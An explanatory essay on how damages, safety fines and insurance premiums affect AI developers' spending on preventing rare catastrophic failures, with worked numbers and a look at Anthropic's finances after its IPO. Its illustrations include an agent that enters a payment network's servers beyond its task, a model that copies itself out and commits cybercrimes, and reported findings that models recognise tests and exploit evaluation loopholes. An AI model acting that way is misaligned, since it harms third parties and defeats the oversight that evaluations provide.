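# How the design of liability and penalties for rare, severe AI failures affects developers' investment in safety

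## What penalties can an AI developer face, and what sets them off?

Courts can order the developer of a powerful AI system to compensate people the system has harmed. Regulators can fine the developer for breaking a safety rule, even if no one was harmed. Insurers or tax authorities can charge it every year for the risk it creates. The choice among such arrangements affects how much a company spends on preventing accidents, so economists and lawyers have compared them since the 1970s, mostly for cars, factories and oil tankers.

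A penalty due after a disaster protects people only to the extent that the developer anticipates the penalty and takes precautions to avoid it. This incentive to take precautions before any failure happens is called the penalty's ex ante incentive. Its strength depends a good deal on what triggers the penalty and when the money is due.

### One failure under three regimes

Suppose a developer sells access to an AI agent, a system that operates software and carries out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. An accounting firm tells the agent to clear a backlog of its clients' unpaid invoices. The agent gets from the firm's computers into the servers of the regional payment network, changes settings to push the stuck transfers through, and disables the network for three days. Shops cannot take cards and wages arrive late. Nearly all of the $2 billion in losses falls on people who have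 never dealt with the developer. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a similar hypothetical, in which a user asks a model to make money and the model hacks into bank accounts.

Under the first regime, the developer owes nothing until the network fails. Then the victims sue under tort law, which lets people claim compensation for harm that others have caused them. The damages they win are a harm-triggered penalty, a payment owed only once serious harm has occurred. How much the developer pays depends on the liability rule, and *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) sets out the two basic ones. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm it caused, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less than reasonable care; otherwise the shops and workers bear their own losses. A court may also add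 punitive damages, a sum beyond the victims' losses meant to punish or deter, if, for example, the developer released the agent after seeing it break into other systems.

Negligence is the usual rule, and courts reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities such as using explosives. Van der Merwe and colleagues think a court could conceivably count developing the most powerful AI systems among these activities, but they note that American courts seldom add new ones. Product liability law, which mixes the two rules, might also apply if courts came to treat AI systems as products.

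The second regime is the conduct penalty, a fine or order for breaking a safety duty, whether or not anyone has come to harm. Suppose a law requires the developer to test, before release, whether its agent enters computers it has no permission to use. The developer skips the test to save a month, an inspector finds out in March, and the developer is fined $10 million. It owes the fine even if the payment network never fails. If the network does fail in October, the skipped test will also count against the developer in a negligence case, because courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence. Compliance gives the developer weaker protection, since by default a company that has met every regulation can still lose a negligence case.

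In the third regime, the developer pays an insurer a premium each January. An auditor first checks the developer's safeguards, such as the limits on what the agent can reach and the staff who can shut it down, and the insurer lowers the premium if the safeguards are good. If the network fails, the insurer compensates the victims up to the policy limit. The premium is a continuing charge, meaning a cost the developer pays at regular intervals because of the risk it creates. Interest on certain bonds and taxes on risk are also continuing charges.

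Pre-harm penalties consist of conduct penalties and continuing charges. Lawyers sometimes classify penalties differently. van der Merwe and colleagues, for instance, call a regulator's fine an "ex post" penalty because it comes after the breach, even though it comes before the accident.

### Two meanings of "continuous"

People who favour steady penalties over rare ones often call the steady ones "continuous". This can mean that the developer pays often, or that the amount owed falls slightly with each small increase in the developer's precautions. A penalty can have either property without the other.

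To illustrate the difference with invented figures, suppose the payment-network failure has a 1 percent chance of happening each year. Tighter access limits and round-the-clock monitoring would cut that chance to 0.5 percent and cost $6 million a year. The expected penalty is the penalty multiplied by the probability of having to pay it. Under strict liability with full damages of $2 billion, the expected penalty is $20 million a year without these safeguards and $10 million with them.

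| Arrangement | Expected yearly cost without the safeguards | With the safeguards | Saving to set against the $6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat yearly fee | $20 million | $20 million | None |
| Premium that follows the audited risk | $20 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Full damages under strict liability | $20 million | $10 million | $10 million |

A penalty or charge is risk-sensitive if it decreases when the developer lowers the true risk, regardless of how often the developer pays it. The developer pays the flat fee every year, but the fee gives it no reason to buy the safeguards. The damages give it the same reason to buy them as the premium does, even though it will probably never pay damages, provided it correctly weighs a small chance of a huge bill.

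*Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (Shavell 2010) compares a tax with liability, using oil tankers as the example. The state taxes each unit of oil carried, but cannot make the tax depend on crew training, pilot boats or sonar, since these are costly to verify or come after the tax is set. In the model, shipowners respond by carrying less oil but take no precautions. (A flat yearly fee on an AI developer would not even limit how much it deploys, unless the fee were high enough to drive it out of business.) Liability gives owners more reason to take precautions because the state has to measure only the harm that occurs, so an owner who trains the crew well lowers his expected damages even if the state never observes the training.

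That advantage shrinks when injurers can escape suit, for example because nobody can trace the harm to them. It also depends on strict liability. Under negligence, Shavell points out in his survey of accident law, a court cannot include a precaution in the standard of care if it cannot observe it, so a defendant gains nothing in court by taking that precaution. A developer may be in that position when its engineers spend a week investigating one odd test result.

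Insurance premiums vary with risk only if someone sets them that way. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes risk-priced premiums as bringing expected losses forward and spreading them over time, and adds that they reward care only as far as the insurer can observe it. Two large American programmes for catastrophic losses, the Price-Anderson regime for nuclear power and the federal terrorism insurance programme, charge what Trout calls essentially flat rates. Conduct penalties respond to risk more narrowly. A developer avoids the fine for skipping the test by running it, and further precautions don't change its exposure to that fine.

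### Four tests of a penalty

Strength at the margin is the amount by which a developer's expected payments fall when it adds one more precaution. This amount can be zero even when the total bill is large, as with the flat fee. It can also be less than the precaution costs. If victims of the payment failure had only an even chance of tracing it to the developer and suing, the safeguards would save $5 million a year in expected damages and would no longer be worth their $6 million cost. The savings also fall short if the developer is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay the full damages a court could order and so is not deterred by the part it cannot pay. A developer with $500 million in assets would save only $2.5 million.

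This kind of calculation can influence a company's decisions only if someone there does it. Salience is how much people notice a possible cost and weigh it when they set budgets and release dates. Insurance premiums are due every year, while a lawsuit may never come and has to compete for attention with a fixed launch date. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that premiums could therefore influence companies more reliably than the speculative risk of future lawsuits. This is a conjecture, and Trout is less sure of the direction of the effect. Large regular premiums might dominate a firm's costs, but the insurance might also make the firm less worried about ruinous liability.

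Predictability is how well a developer can forecast what it will owe and how its precautions will change that amount. Damages are currently hard to predict. American tort law differs from state to state, and there is little or no case law on the makers of general-purpose AI. Cases can take years or even decades to reach final judgment, and most viable claims settle first, so companies have few judgments from which to learn what counts as reasonable care. Whether a harm was "foreseeable" can decide a case, and courts use the word flexibly. Fines set by a published schedule are far easier to forecast, and so is next year's insurance premium if the insurer explains how it sets the price.

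Then there is the cost of error, meaning what follows when a court, regulator or insurer gets the harm, the risk or the level of care wrong. The damage depends on the instrument:

- Courts that misjudge care unpredictably push defendants to take more than the reasonable amount, as a margin of safety. If Shavell is right about the incentives, a standard that everyone knows to be too low leads companies to do just that much and no more, and one that is far too high leads them to ignore it and accept liability.
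- A charge set at the industry's average risk is too heavy for the safest companies and too light for the most dangerous.
- Negligence can also discourage a company from looking for trouble. An internal report on a model's dangers may later help a plaintiff, so van der Merwe and colleagues warn that developers may investigate and document less than they should.

These tests overlap with an older list of criteria. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) compared how well the two systems serve society by asking who knows more about the risk, whether injurers can pay, whether they might escape suit, and what administration costs. For the developer, inability to pay and escape from suit reduce the penalty's strength at the margin, while the question of who knows more bears mostly on error. Administrative cost hardly affects the developer's incentive, but it matters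 to everyone else. Several estimates cited in Shavell's later survey put the liability system's administrative costs at a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

### What counts as safety investment

Safety investment means the money, staff, computing power and delay that a developer accepts to make severe failures less likely or less harmful. In the payment case, it would include the skipped test, the month it would have taken, the monitoring staff, and the computing time to run the agent through thousands of simulated networks before release. It would also cover safeguards against misuse, security against theft of the model, and careful deliberation before a risky launch.

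Outsiders can hardly measure how much a developer invests in safety. Delays don't appear in a company's accounts, and nobody outside the company knows when it would otherwise have released the system. Spending on engineers and computers to make an agent safer often makes it more useful too, so a company can label that spending either way. Spending is also a poor guide to protection, since a developer can pay for a long test that finds nothing because the test was bad. Good tests are getting harder to run. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, guided by over 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. They also count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but these documents describe how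 a company plans to manage risks and don't measure its spending.

A clean record is also weak evidence that a developer is safe. On the figures above, a developer without the safeguards has about a 90 percent chance of going ten years without a failure, and one with them has about a 95 percent chance. An insurer or regulator who looked only at accidents could not tell the two apart. Pre-harm penalties therefore have to be based on something other than harm, and how well they work depends heavily on how closely that measure tracks the true risk.

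### Why rare, severe failures differ from frequent small ones

Trout sorts accidents by whether the victims are the company's customers and whether the harm is small and frequent or catastrophic, by which he means infrequent, sudden and above $100 million. He gives AI examples of all four combinations.

| | Product accident (victims are customers) | Non-product accident (victims are third parties) |
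|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A consumer follows faulty advice from a model and suffers a minor harm | A model reproduces someone else's copyrighted material |
| Catastrophic | A coding agent puts a bug into a client's core platform and causes widespread shutdowns | A model still in testing copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone stops it |

In the payment case, the accounting firm's own losses belong in the lower left box and everyone else's belong in the lower right, where the ordinary pressures on a company are weakest. Shavell explains that customers who perceive a risk will pay less for the product, so a seller has some reason to be careful even without liability. But the shopkeeper whose card terminal goes dead was never going to buy the agent, and so can't bargain down its price. Trout concludes that insurers have the most to contribute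 in this box. He works for an AI insurance company, which has an interest in that conclusion but did not fund the article.

Frequency matters because developers and insurers can learn from repeated small harms. After a few hundred copyright complaints, a developer knows roughly what a complaint costs and which filters reduce them, and an insurer can use one year's claims to price the next. Rare disasters leave few past cases to learn from. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve rapidly while evidence about their risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. Trout treats catastrophic AI accidents as infrequent for a related reason: for an insurer, low frequency in a new technology means the probability is very uncertain and will stay so for some time. The 1 percent in the payment example was an assumption, and a real developer, its insurer and its regulator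 would all have to guess the figure.

The remaining difference is the size of the possible loss. The insurance market Lloyd's (2023) modelled a cyber attack on a major payments system and put the global loss at $3.5 trillion, of which $1.1 trillion fell on the United States over five years. According to The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion*, the researchers gave the scenario roughly a 3.3 percent chance, or one occurrence in 30 years. The scenario involves a deliberate worldwide attack and no AI agent, so it is weak evidence of how often an AI system might cause such a failure, but it does show how large a payments failure can become. No company could pay damages that large, and a developer that knows this has reason to plan only for the part it could pay.

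## In theory, does it matter whether a developer pays after a disaster or steadily beforehand?

Economists usually start by assuming that the developer can pay for any harm it causes, knows the odds of a disaster, and is risk-neutral, meaning it treats a 1 percent chance of losing $100 the same as a certain loss of $1. Each year it chooses an amount x to spend on safety. The probability of a disaster that year, p(x), falls as x rises, and a disaster does harm D. The yearly cost to society is then x + p(x)D, the safety spending plus the expected harm. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, treats the x that minimizes this sum as the ideal level of care.

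Suppose a disaster would do $100 billion of harm and its yearly probability is 1% × e^(−x/100), where x is the developer's yearly safety spending in millions of dollars. With no spending, the risk is 1 percent and the expected harm is $1 billion a year. Each additional $100 million of spending removes about 63 percent of the remaining risk. The first million prevents nearly $10 million of expected harm, but at x = 100 × ln(10), or about $230 million, one more dollar prevents only one dollar of expected harm. Beyond that point, further spending exceeds the harm it prevents. At that level of spending, the risk is 0.1 percent, and the total cost to society, counting both safety spending and expected harm, has fallen from $1 billion a year to about $330 million.

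Under strict liability with full damages, the developer's own expected cost is also x + p(x)D, so it spends the same $230 million on safety. It pays no damages in 999 years out of 1,000 and $100 billion in the remaining year. If the state instead levies a continuing charge equal to p(x)D, the developer minimises the same sum and again spends $230 million, but it now pays a charge of $100 million every year. A flat charge of $100 million a year again leads to no safety spending, because x + 100 is smallest when x is zero, and the risk stays at 1 percent.

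So a solvent, well-informed, risk-neutral developer does not care whether it pays early or late, as long as the payment rises and falls with the risk. Long delays are an exception. If courts took ten years to award the $100 billion, a developer that discounts future money at 5 percent a year would treat the award as about $61 billion and spend only $181 million on safety. Adding interest to the damages at the same rate would correct this.

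### The case for rare, large penalties

Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, used this indifference to argue for penalties that are rare and large. Suppose a regulator wants developers who skip a safety test to pay $10 million on average. It can inspect every developer every year and fine offenders $10 million, or inspect one in ten and fine offenders $100 million. A risk-neutral developer is indifferent between the two, but the second needs a tenth of the inspectors. Paying for inspections uses up real resources, while a fine mostly moves money from one party to another. By the same reasoning, the regulator should keep making inspections rarer and fines larger, until there is a tiny chance of an enormous fine.

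Liability costs even less to administer, since the courts do nothing until someone is hurt. Shavell gives the extreme case of a precaution that removes the danger completely. If the threat of damages makes everyone take it, the liability system costs nothing to run, whereas a regulator would still have to check compliance.

Becker's reasoning also explains why damages might need to exceed the harm. Suppose victims can prove their case only half the time. The developer then expects to pay $50 billion for a $100 billion disaster, so it spends $161 million on safety instead of $230 million and runs twice the risk. Courts can correct this by setting damages equal to the harm divided by the probability that the developer has to pay, which here is $200 billion. Economists call this the damages multiplier, and it is their main argument for punitive damages.

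If victims succeed only one time in ten, the developer spends nothing on precautions. Its expected damages are still $100 million a year, but spending the first $1 million on precautions would reduce them by no more than $1 million. The multiplier would raise damages to $1 trillion, which no developer could pay and courts would be unlikely to award. Weil (2024), a law professor who favours strict liability for AI developers, notes in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and that judges are reluctant to let them reach a high multiple of the victims' losses.

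### Liability, regulation or both

The four criteria in Shavell's 1984 article can conflict, with some favoring liability and others regulation. His formal model shows the trade-offs among all of them except administrative cost. In the model, each company knows how much harm it could do, but the regulator knows only the average and has to set one standard for all companies. Liability lets each company fit its precautions to its own risk, but a company will take too little precaution if it might escape suit or could not pay in full.

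A version of the $100 billion example with two developers shows this. Suppose a failure would do $20 billion of harm at one developer and $180 billion at the other, with the same formula for the probability of failure. Both developers could pay for the harm, but victims have only a 50% chance of suing successfully. The regulator knows that the average harm is $100 billion but cannot tell which developer is which.

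| Arrangement | Spending by the $20 billion developer | Spending by the $180 billion developer | Total cost to society (precautions plus expected harm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 69 | 289 | 558 |
| Strict liability alone | 0 | 220 | 620 |
| One safety standard for both | 230 | 230 | 661 |
| Strict liability with a lower standard | 69 | 220 | 589 |

(All figures are in millions of dollars a year.)

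A standard alone makes the less dangerous developer spend too much on safety and lets the more dangerous one spend too little. Under liability alone, the less dangerous developer spends nothing on safety. Combining the two works better than using either alone, and the regulator can lower the standard from $230 million to $69 million because the threat of damages makes the more dangerous developer spend well above it.

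Shavell proves this more generally. When the chance of escaping suit or a shortage of assets weakens liability only moderately, the best policy combines liability with regulation and sets the regulatory standard lower than if regulation stood alone. When liability is very weak, it adds nothing to regulation. If victims in the example had a one-in-ten chance of suing successfully, the threat of damages would not move either developer above the $230 million standard.

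On Shavell's criteria, there is a good case for addressing severe AI failures with both liability and measures that apply before any harm occurs. A developer probably knows more about its own system than any agency does, which favours liability. Weil also expects the harm to be easier to trace than harm from greenhouse gases, where nobody can link a particular flood to a particular emitter. But the harm from a large enough failure would exceed the developer's assets, and Shavell argues that liability alone may be seriously inadequate for risks of that kind, such as dam collapses and nuclear accidents.

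A developer that can always pay and never escapes suit may still take the wrong amount of care under negligence, because it has to guess what a court will consider reasonable. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, study this problem. In their model the court sets the standard of care after the accident, and gets it right on average but sometimes too high or too low. The company takes account of two effects when it considers spending another dollar:

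- The dollar reduces expected accident costs, but the company counts only part of that saving, since the court might have cleared it anyway. This leads to too little care.
- The dollar also improves the company's chance of being on the right side of the standard and so owing nothing. This benefit goes to the company alone and leads to too much care.

Whether the developer takes too much care or too little depends on how uncertain the court's standard is. In the $100 billion example, suppose the developer's beliefs about that standard follow a bell curve centred on the ideal $230 million. With a standard deviation of $20 million, the developer spends about $252 million to be safe. With a standard deviation of $150 million, it spends about $210 million, because a little extra care hardly changes its chances in court. Too much care gives way to too little at a standard deviation of roughly $80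 million. Kolstad and colleagues give genetic engineering as an example of a new technology whose legal standard is very uncertain. AI developers probably face similar uncertainty, since they have almost no case law to go on.

Kolstad and colleagues conclude that a safety standard set in advance can correct these errors. Like Shavell, they find that a regulator should set the standard lower than it would if there were no liability. In a comment on the article, Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) considered the argument incomplete and completed it with one mild assumption. If the result holds, a testing requirement that looks too weak by itself may be about right for a developer that can also be sued.

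### Whose estimate of the risk should count?

So far the developer has known the true p(x). Suppose instead that it believes the risk is a tenth of the true level. Under strict liability, it multiplies the $100 billion by its own low estimate and spends nothing on safety. Under a charge that the regulator calculates from the correct p(x), it spends $230 million regardless of its own estimate, because it can see on the schedule how much each precaution will save. Timing now matters because the developer's safety spending depends on its own estimate of the risk if it pays after the harm, but on the regulator's if it pays in advance.

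*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) models this difference. In the model, the developer chooses how many people may use its system but not how much to spend on safety, so the results are relevant to decisions about testing and release. In the first of two periods, the developer can release the system to everyone or try it on a limited group. A larger trial is more likely to reveal how harmful the system is, but it also exposes more people to that harm. In the second period, the developer releases the system to everyone or withdraws it. The developer is more optimistic than the regulator about the danger.

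The first policy is a tax equal to the harm that actually occurs, which works like strict liability with full damages. If the developer and regulator hold the same beliefs, the tax leads the developer to test and release exactly as the regulator wants. But a developer that is more optimistic than the regulator expects a smaller tax bill, so it releases systems the regulator would hold back. A developer certain that its system is harmless ignores the tax, however high the rate.

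The alternative is to tax developers in advance, based on the harm the regulator expects. This works in the second period, because the regulator has the trial results by then. It can set the tax at zero for a system it considers beneficial and take all the revenue from one it considers harmful, so every developer makes the right choice.

The problem arises in the first period, because an optimistic developer expects the trial to go well and lead to a profitable release. It values the trial more than the regulator does and wants to run it on too many people. To correct this, the regulator would need to know how optimistic the developer is, but every developer would claim to be worried because optimists would face a higher tax. The best single tax rate suits the average developer, so others run trials that are too large or too small.

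With two-stage approval, the regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes. The regulator first decides whether the system needs a trial and, if so, caps the number of users. An optimistic developer wants at least that many users, so it releases the system to exactly the number allowed. After seeing the results, the regulator permits full release or orders the system off the market. In the model, this produces the ideal outcome even when a developer's payments cannot exceed its revenue. Under the same limit, the tax on actual harm does not produce the ideal outcome, even if everyone agrees about the risk.

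Approval has only a limited advantage over taxes. Guerreiro and colleagues compare it with taxes charged at a fixed rate per user, and they acknowledge that a tax schedule with sudden jumps, which confiscates the revenue of any developer that departs from the ideal plan, would do equally well. They also assume that everyone sees the trial results and that withdrawing a system undoes its effects in the second period. The second assumption would not hold for a model that someone had already stolen or copied. The outcome is ideal only by the regulator's estimate of the risk, so a regulator that was too pessimistic would use the same procedure to keep useful systems off the market.

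Weil draws nearly the opposite lesson from disagreement about AI risk. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) argues that safety rules and approval systems require some prior agreement on how dangerous AI is, and that experts are nowhere near it. Rules written in the middle of such a dispute may come out far too loose or far too strict. Liability needs no agreement beforehand. A developer that considers its system safe can release it, and pays if it turns out to be wrong. (Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill that would make developers liable for some harms even where nobody can show they were careless.)

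Weil also doubts that a tax on AI risk is practical. A government can tax carbon because it knows roughly how much a ton of carbon dioxide adds to climate damage, but he argues that nobody knows how much a particular decision in an AI laboratory adds to the risk of catastrophe. A jury would at least have a real failure to examine. Strict liability would also reward developers for discovering new precautions, while a rule can only require precautions regulators already know about.

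As Weil argues, a legislature can pass a liability law without settling how dangerous AI is, but the developer then has to estimate the danger before each release. That is an advantage if the developer is well informed and a serious weakness if it is complacent. Shavell reached a similar conclusion in 1983, in a version of his model where companies know their own circumstances but only the regulator knows how dangerous the activity is in general. In that version, regulation does better when the danger is much greater than companies suppose, while liability alone can be enough if they overestimate it.

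The dispute therefore depends largely on whether developers are too optimistic. Guerreiro and colleagues call this a natural assumption and do not try to measure it. They quote a 2025 interview in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, says he expects serious short-term problems in cybersecurity and biology, and that the only proper way to deal with such risks is to release products and learn from them. Altman acknowledges the danger but, like the developer in their model, places a high value on learning through release. Also, if several companies could release a dangerous system, the most optimistic one is likely to release first, even if the average company judges the risk correctly.

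Weil's own proposal for the largest disasters, which no developer could pay for, brings back the need to estimate the risk. He would have courts add punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have gone much worse. In his example, an AI system does $10 million of harm in a clinical trial, and the jury decides that deploying it also carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The punitive damages are $2 billion. If the jury had put the chance at 0.02 percent, they would be $200 million. Weil admits that such estimates are very hard to make, but replies that regulators have to make them too, earlier and with less information. That is a fair reply, but a developer deciding how much to spend on safety has to predict the jury's figure years in advance.

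### When liability cuts into profits

In the basic model, a cost the developer cannot avoid has no effect on its safety spending. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) shows how such a cost could reduce that spending. In its setup, one company provides a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. Accidents such as bad legal advice cost money. The provider and the businesses can both reduce these costs by paying for more safety training, but some of the cost remains however much they spend.

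Tsoy then makes the provider liable as well. The reducible part of the new liability encourages safety spending, since each accident prevented now saves more money. The unavoidable part makes the service less profitable, so the businesses sell less and have fewer accidents to prevent, which weakens the reason to invest. In Tsoy's model, the incentive to invest is roughly proportional to the profit margin multiplied by the reducible accident cost. With a margin of 50 cents and a reducible cost of 5 cents per unit sold, another 5 cents of reducible cost nearly doubles the incentive, whereas 5 cents of unavoidable cost lowers it by a tenth.

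Who pays first matters less, because if the law only moves existing liability from the travel agencies to the provider, the provider raises its fees and safety spending stays the same. In the model, minimum safety standards do not reduce safety spending. Strict enough standards increase it, but they also cut profits and could drive the provider out of the market.

Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and covers only lower-impact errors that decline predictably as training data grows, and explicitly excludes catastrophic risk. But the distinction between reducible and unavoidable costs probably applies to severe failures too. If a developer has no known way to make a $100 billion failure less likely, neither damages nor a yearly charge will give it a reason to spend more on precautions, though either might lead it to delay the release or look for precautions that work.

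## What happens when the harm is larger than the developer can pay?

The $100 billion example assumed that the developer could pay for any harm it caused. If it can't, strict liability and a yearly charge no longer give it the same incentive. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) used a model to show that injurers who can't pay in full for the harm they cause take too little care under strict liability.

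Suppose the developer in the example has only $20 billion to lose. Its expected yearly cost is then x + p(x) × $20 billion, which is smallest at x = 100 × ln(2). The developer therefore spends about $69 million a year on safety instead of the ideal $230 million, and the yearly risk is 0.5 percent, five times the ideal. A developer with only $10 billion to lose spends nothing, because the first $1 million of precautions would save it slightly less than $1 million, and the risk stays at 1 percent. With this formula, halving the amount a developer can lose doubles the risk it accepts, until it spends nothing on safety.

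Larger awards wouldn't make the first developer spend more on safety. If a court ordered it to pay $200 billion or $1 trillion, it would still lose $20 billion and still spend $69 million. The damages multiplier therefore fails here too. If victims could prove their case only half the time, this developer would expect to lose $10 billion per disaster and would spend nothing on safety, however large the award.

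A yearly charge equal to the expected harm avoids this problem. Even a developer with $10 billion can afford the $100 million it would owe at the ideal level of care, or the $1 billion it would owe with no precautions, so it still spends the full $230 million on precautions. But the charge would cover little of the victims' losses unless the state or an insurer paid the rest. If the disaster came after ten years of $100 million payments, those payments would total $1 billion, or 1 percent of the harm.

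Limited assets also distort the decision to release a system. The developer with $20 billion expects to pay $169 million a year, with $69 million going to safety and $100 million to losses. It will therefore release a system that earns $200 million a year, although the system would cost society $330 million a year even with ideal precautions. Laws can require companies to hold minimum assets or liability insurance before they start, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such rules may shut out some companies whose activities are worthwhile.

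The problem is less severe under negligence, because a developer that meets the court's standard owes nothing. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, notes that the two liability rules give different incentives when the injurer cannot pay in full. Suppose developers know that courts will require $230 million of safety spending. The developer with $20 billion would ignore the standard, because it would then expect to pay only $169 million. But a developer with more than about $37 billion to lose would comply, even if it could pay little more than a third of the damages. Negligence has this advantage only if courts can observe the precautions and developers know the standard in advance, and neither is assured for AI.

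In Shavell's model, as MacMinn also notes, care does not cost money; it might be effort or attention. When care does cost money, spending on it has a second effect, which is to reduce the cash left for victims and other creditors if the developer goes bankrupt. Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, shows that an injurer facing possible bankruptcy may therefore take too much care as well as too little, and that richer injurers are not always more careful.

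Beard's effect is tiny for very unlikely disasters. A developer with a 0.5 percent chance of bankruptcy gets a discount of about half a percent on its precautions. In the example, the effect would lead the developer with $20 billion to spend only about $150,000 more a year. It would spend more than the ideal $230 million only if it could pay at least 99.9 percent of the damages. The effect matters more for companies that are likely to go bankrupt but could pay nearly all of the damages.

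### Evidence from hazardous industries

If limited assets protect a company from liability, some companies may arrange to keep few assets in the business that does the dangerous work. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, looked for this pattern in American industries between 1967 and 1980, focusing on hazards such as workplace carcinogens, which cause disease many years after exposure. A small company is more likely than a large one to have paid out its profits and closed by the time the claims arrive. They compared industries with different levels of hazard and estimated that the wish to escape liability had increased the number of small corporations by roughly 20 percent.

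The study shows hazardous work moving to companies that are harder to sue, but it doesn't measure how safety changed there. Hazardous industries also differ from others in many ways, and small companies may have faced lighter regulation, which would also have attracted hazardous work.

Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, come closer to measuring precautions. In 1998 the US Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Bestfoods* on when a parent company must pay to clean up a subsidiary's pollution. The ruling gave parents more protection in parts of the country where courts had not already protected them. Akey and Appel found that toxic emissions rose by 5 to 9 percent at plants whose parents had gained protection, relative to plants whose parents already had it. The evidence suggests that the cause was lower investment in pollution control rather than higher production.

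This is good evidence that companies invest less in prevention when courts can reach fewer of their assets. The change is much smaller than the fivefold increase in risk in the worked example, but the ruling removed only part of the parents' liability, and regulators could still penalise the plants. Toxic emissions are also routine and measurable, so the study cannot show how managers would respond to a cap on liability for a disaster they have never seen.

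Training the most powerful AI models costs too much for small shell companies, but deploying a model is cheaper. A company with almost no assets can download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, and run agents on it. Grandhi (2026) observes in *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test* that open-weight models are closing the gap with the leading closed ones. If courts held large developers strictly liable, some of the riskiest uses might move to companies with few assets to lose, much as Ringleb and Wiggins found.

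### How much could a leading AI developer pay?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published detailed accounts when it filed a prospectus on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). In November it sold 956 million shares at $83 each, as WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports, and a private placement was to bring in another $26 billion. With about $79 billion from the share sale, the total is about $237 billion, before fees and any spending since September.

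Anthropic can now pay for far more harm than most writing on AI liability assumed a developer could. Friedman (2025) argues in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that no single developer could pay for a large enough catastrophe, and gives two disasters as reference points. Hurricane Katrina did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Anthropic could now pay for damage on Katrina's scale out of its liquid assets, but it could not come close to paying for a pandemic like that one. $16 trillion is about 12 times the company's market value after its first day of trading, which was roughly $1.3 trillion according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*.

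So Anthropic could pay for the $100 billion disaster in the worked example, at least for now, but it has promised much of its money to others. The Tech Portal counts about $895.4 billion in committed purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, of which $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would take in about $68 billion over the same period. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026), in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement*, note that some of the contracts are easy to leave. For example, Anthropic can end a lease of computing power from SpaceX from 2027 with 90 days' notice. Under other contracts it must pay whether or not it uses the computers, and Grandhi puts the fixed or minimum commitments for computing at nearly $266 billion.

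These commitments matter most to victims. In an American bankruptcy, people with an unpaid court award usually share what is left with suppliers and other unsecured creditors. If a developer failed with $200 billion in assets, owing $1 trillion to victims and $300 billion to suppliers and lenders, each creditor would get about 15 cents on the dollar. Shareholders would lose everything however the creditors divided the money, so the division hardly affects shareholders' incentive to prevent the disaster.

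Insurance adds little to what a developer can pay. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes the prospectus as warning that a catastrophic AI incident may exceed what any "single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" can cover. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports that the company may also be unable to insure some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. Companies list risks broadly in prospectuses, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so these warnings are weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. But they are consistent with what is known of the insurance market. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, citing the *Financial Times*, puts OpenAI's cover for emerging AI risks at only about $300 million, or 0.3 percent of a $100 billion loss.

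Developers also have little reason to buy more insurance. A company that has only $20 billion can lose no more than that in a $100 billion disaster, so insuring the other $80 billion would protect only the victims.

### Share value or cash?

A developer worth $1.3 trillion with $237 billion in liquid assets could treat either figure as the most it can lose, and the difference matters for the largest disasters. Suppose the harm is $3.5 trillion, the loss in Lloyd's payments scenario, and the risk formula is unchanged.

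| What the developer counts as its possible loss | Safety spending a year | Yearly risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| The whole harm, $3.5 trillion | $586 million | 1 in 35,000 |
| Its market value, $1.3 trillion | $487 million | 1 in 13,000 |
| Its liquid assets, $237 billion | $317 million | About 1 in 2,400 |

Legally, the higher figure is more accurate. A company that owes more than it has in cash can borrow, issue new shares or sell the business, as long as somebody still wants it. Its owners can lose the full value of their shares, but no more. This includes the people in charge at Anthropic, where the chief executive and his six co-founders own about 10 percent of the company and together hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. Their stake is worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price, according to The Paypers.

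A severe failure might destroy most of the share value before any court reached a verdict, because customers could leave and governments could halt deployment. Victims would then collect little of the $1.3 trillion, but shareholders would still lose it, and the prospect of that loss gives them a reason to be careful even without liability. This incentive is less precise than damages, because the fall in the share price depends more on publicity and politics than on how many people were hurt, and the developer might lose nothing if nobody traced the failure to it.

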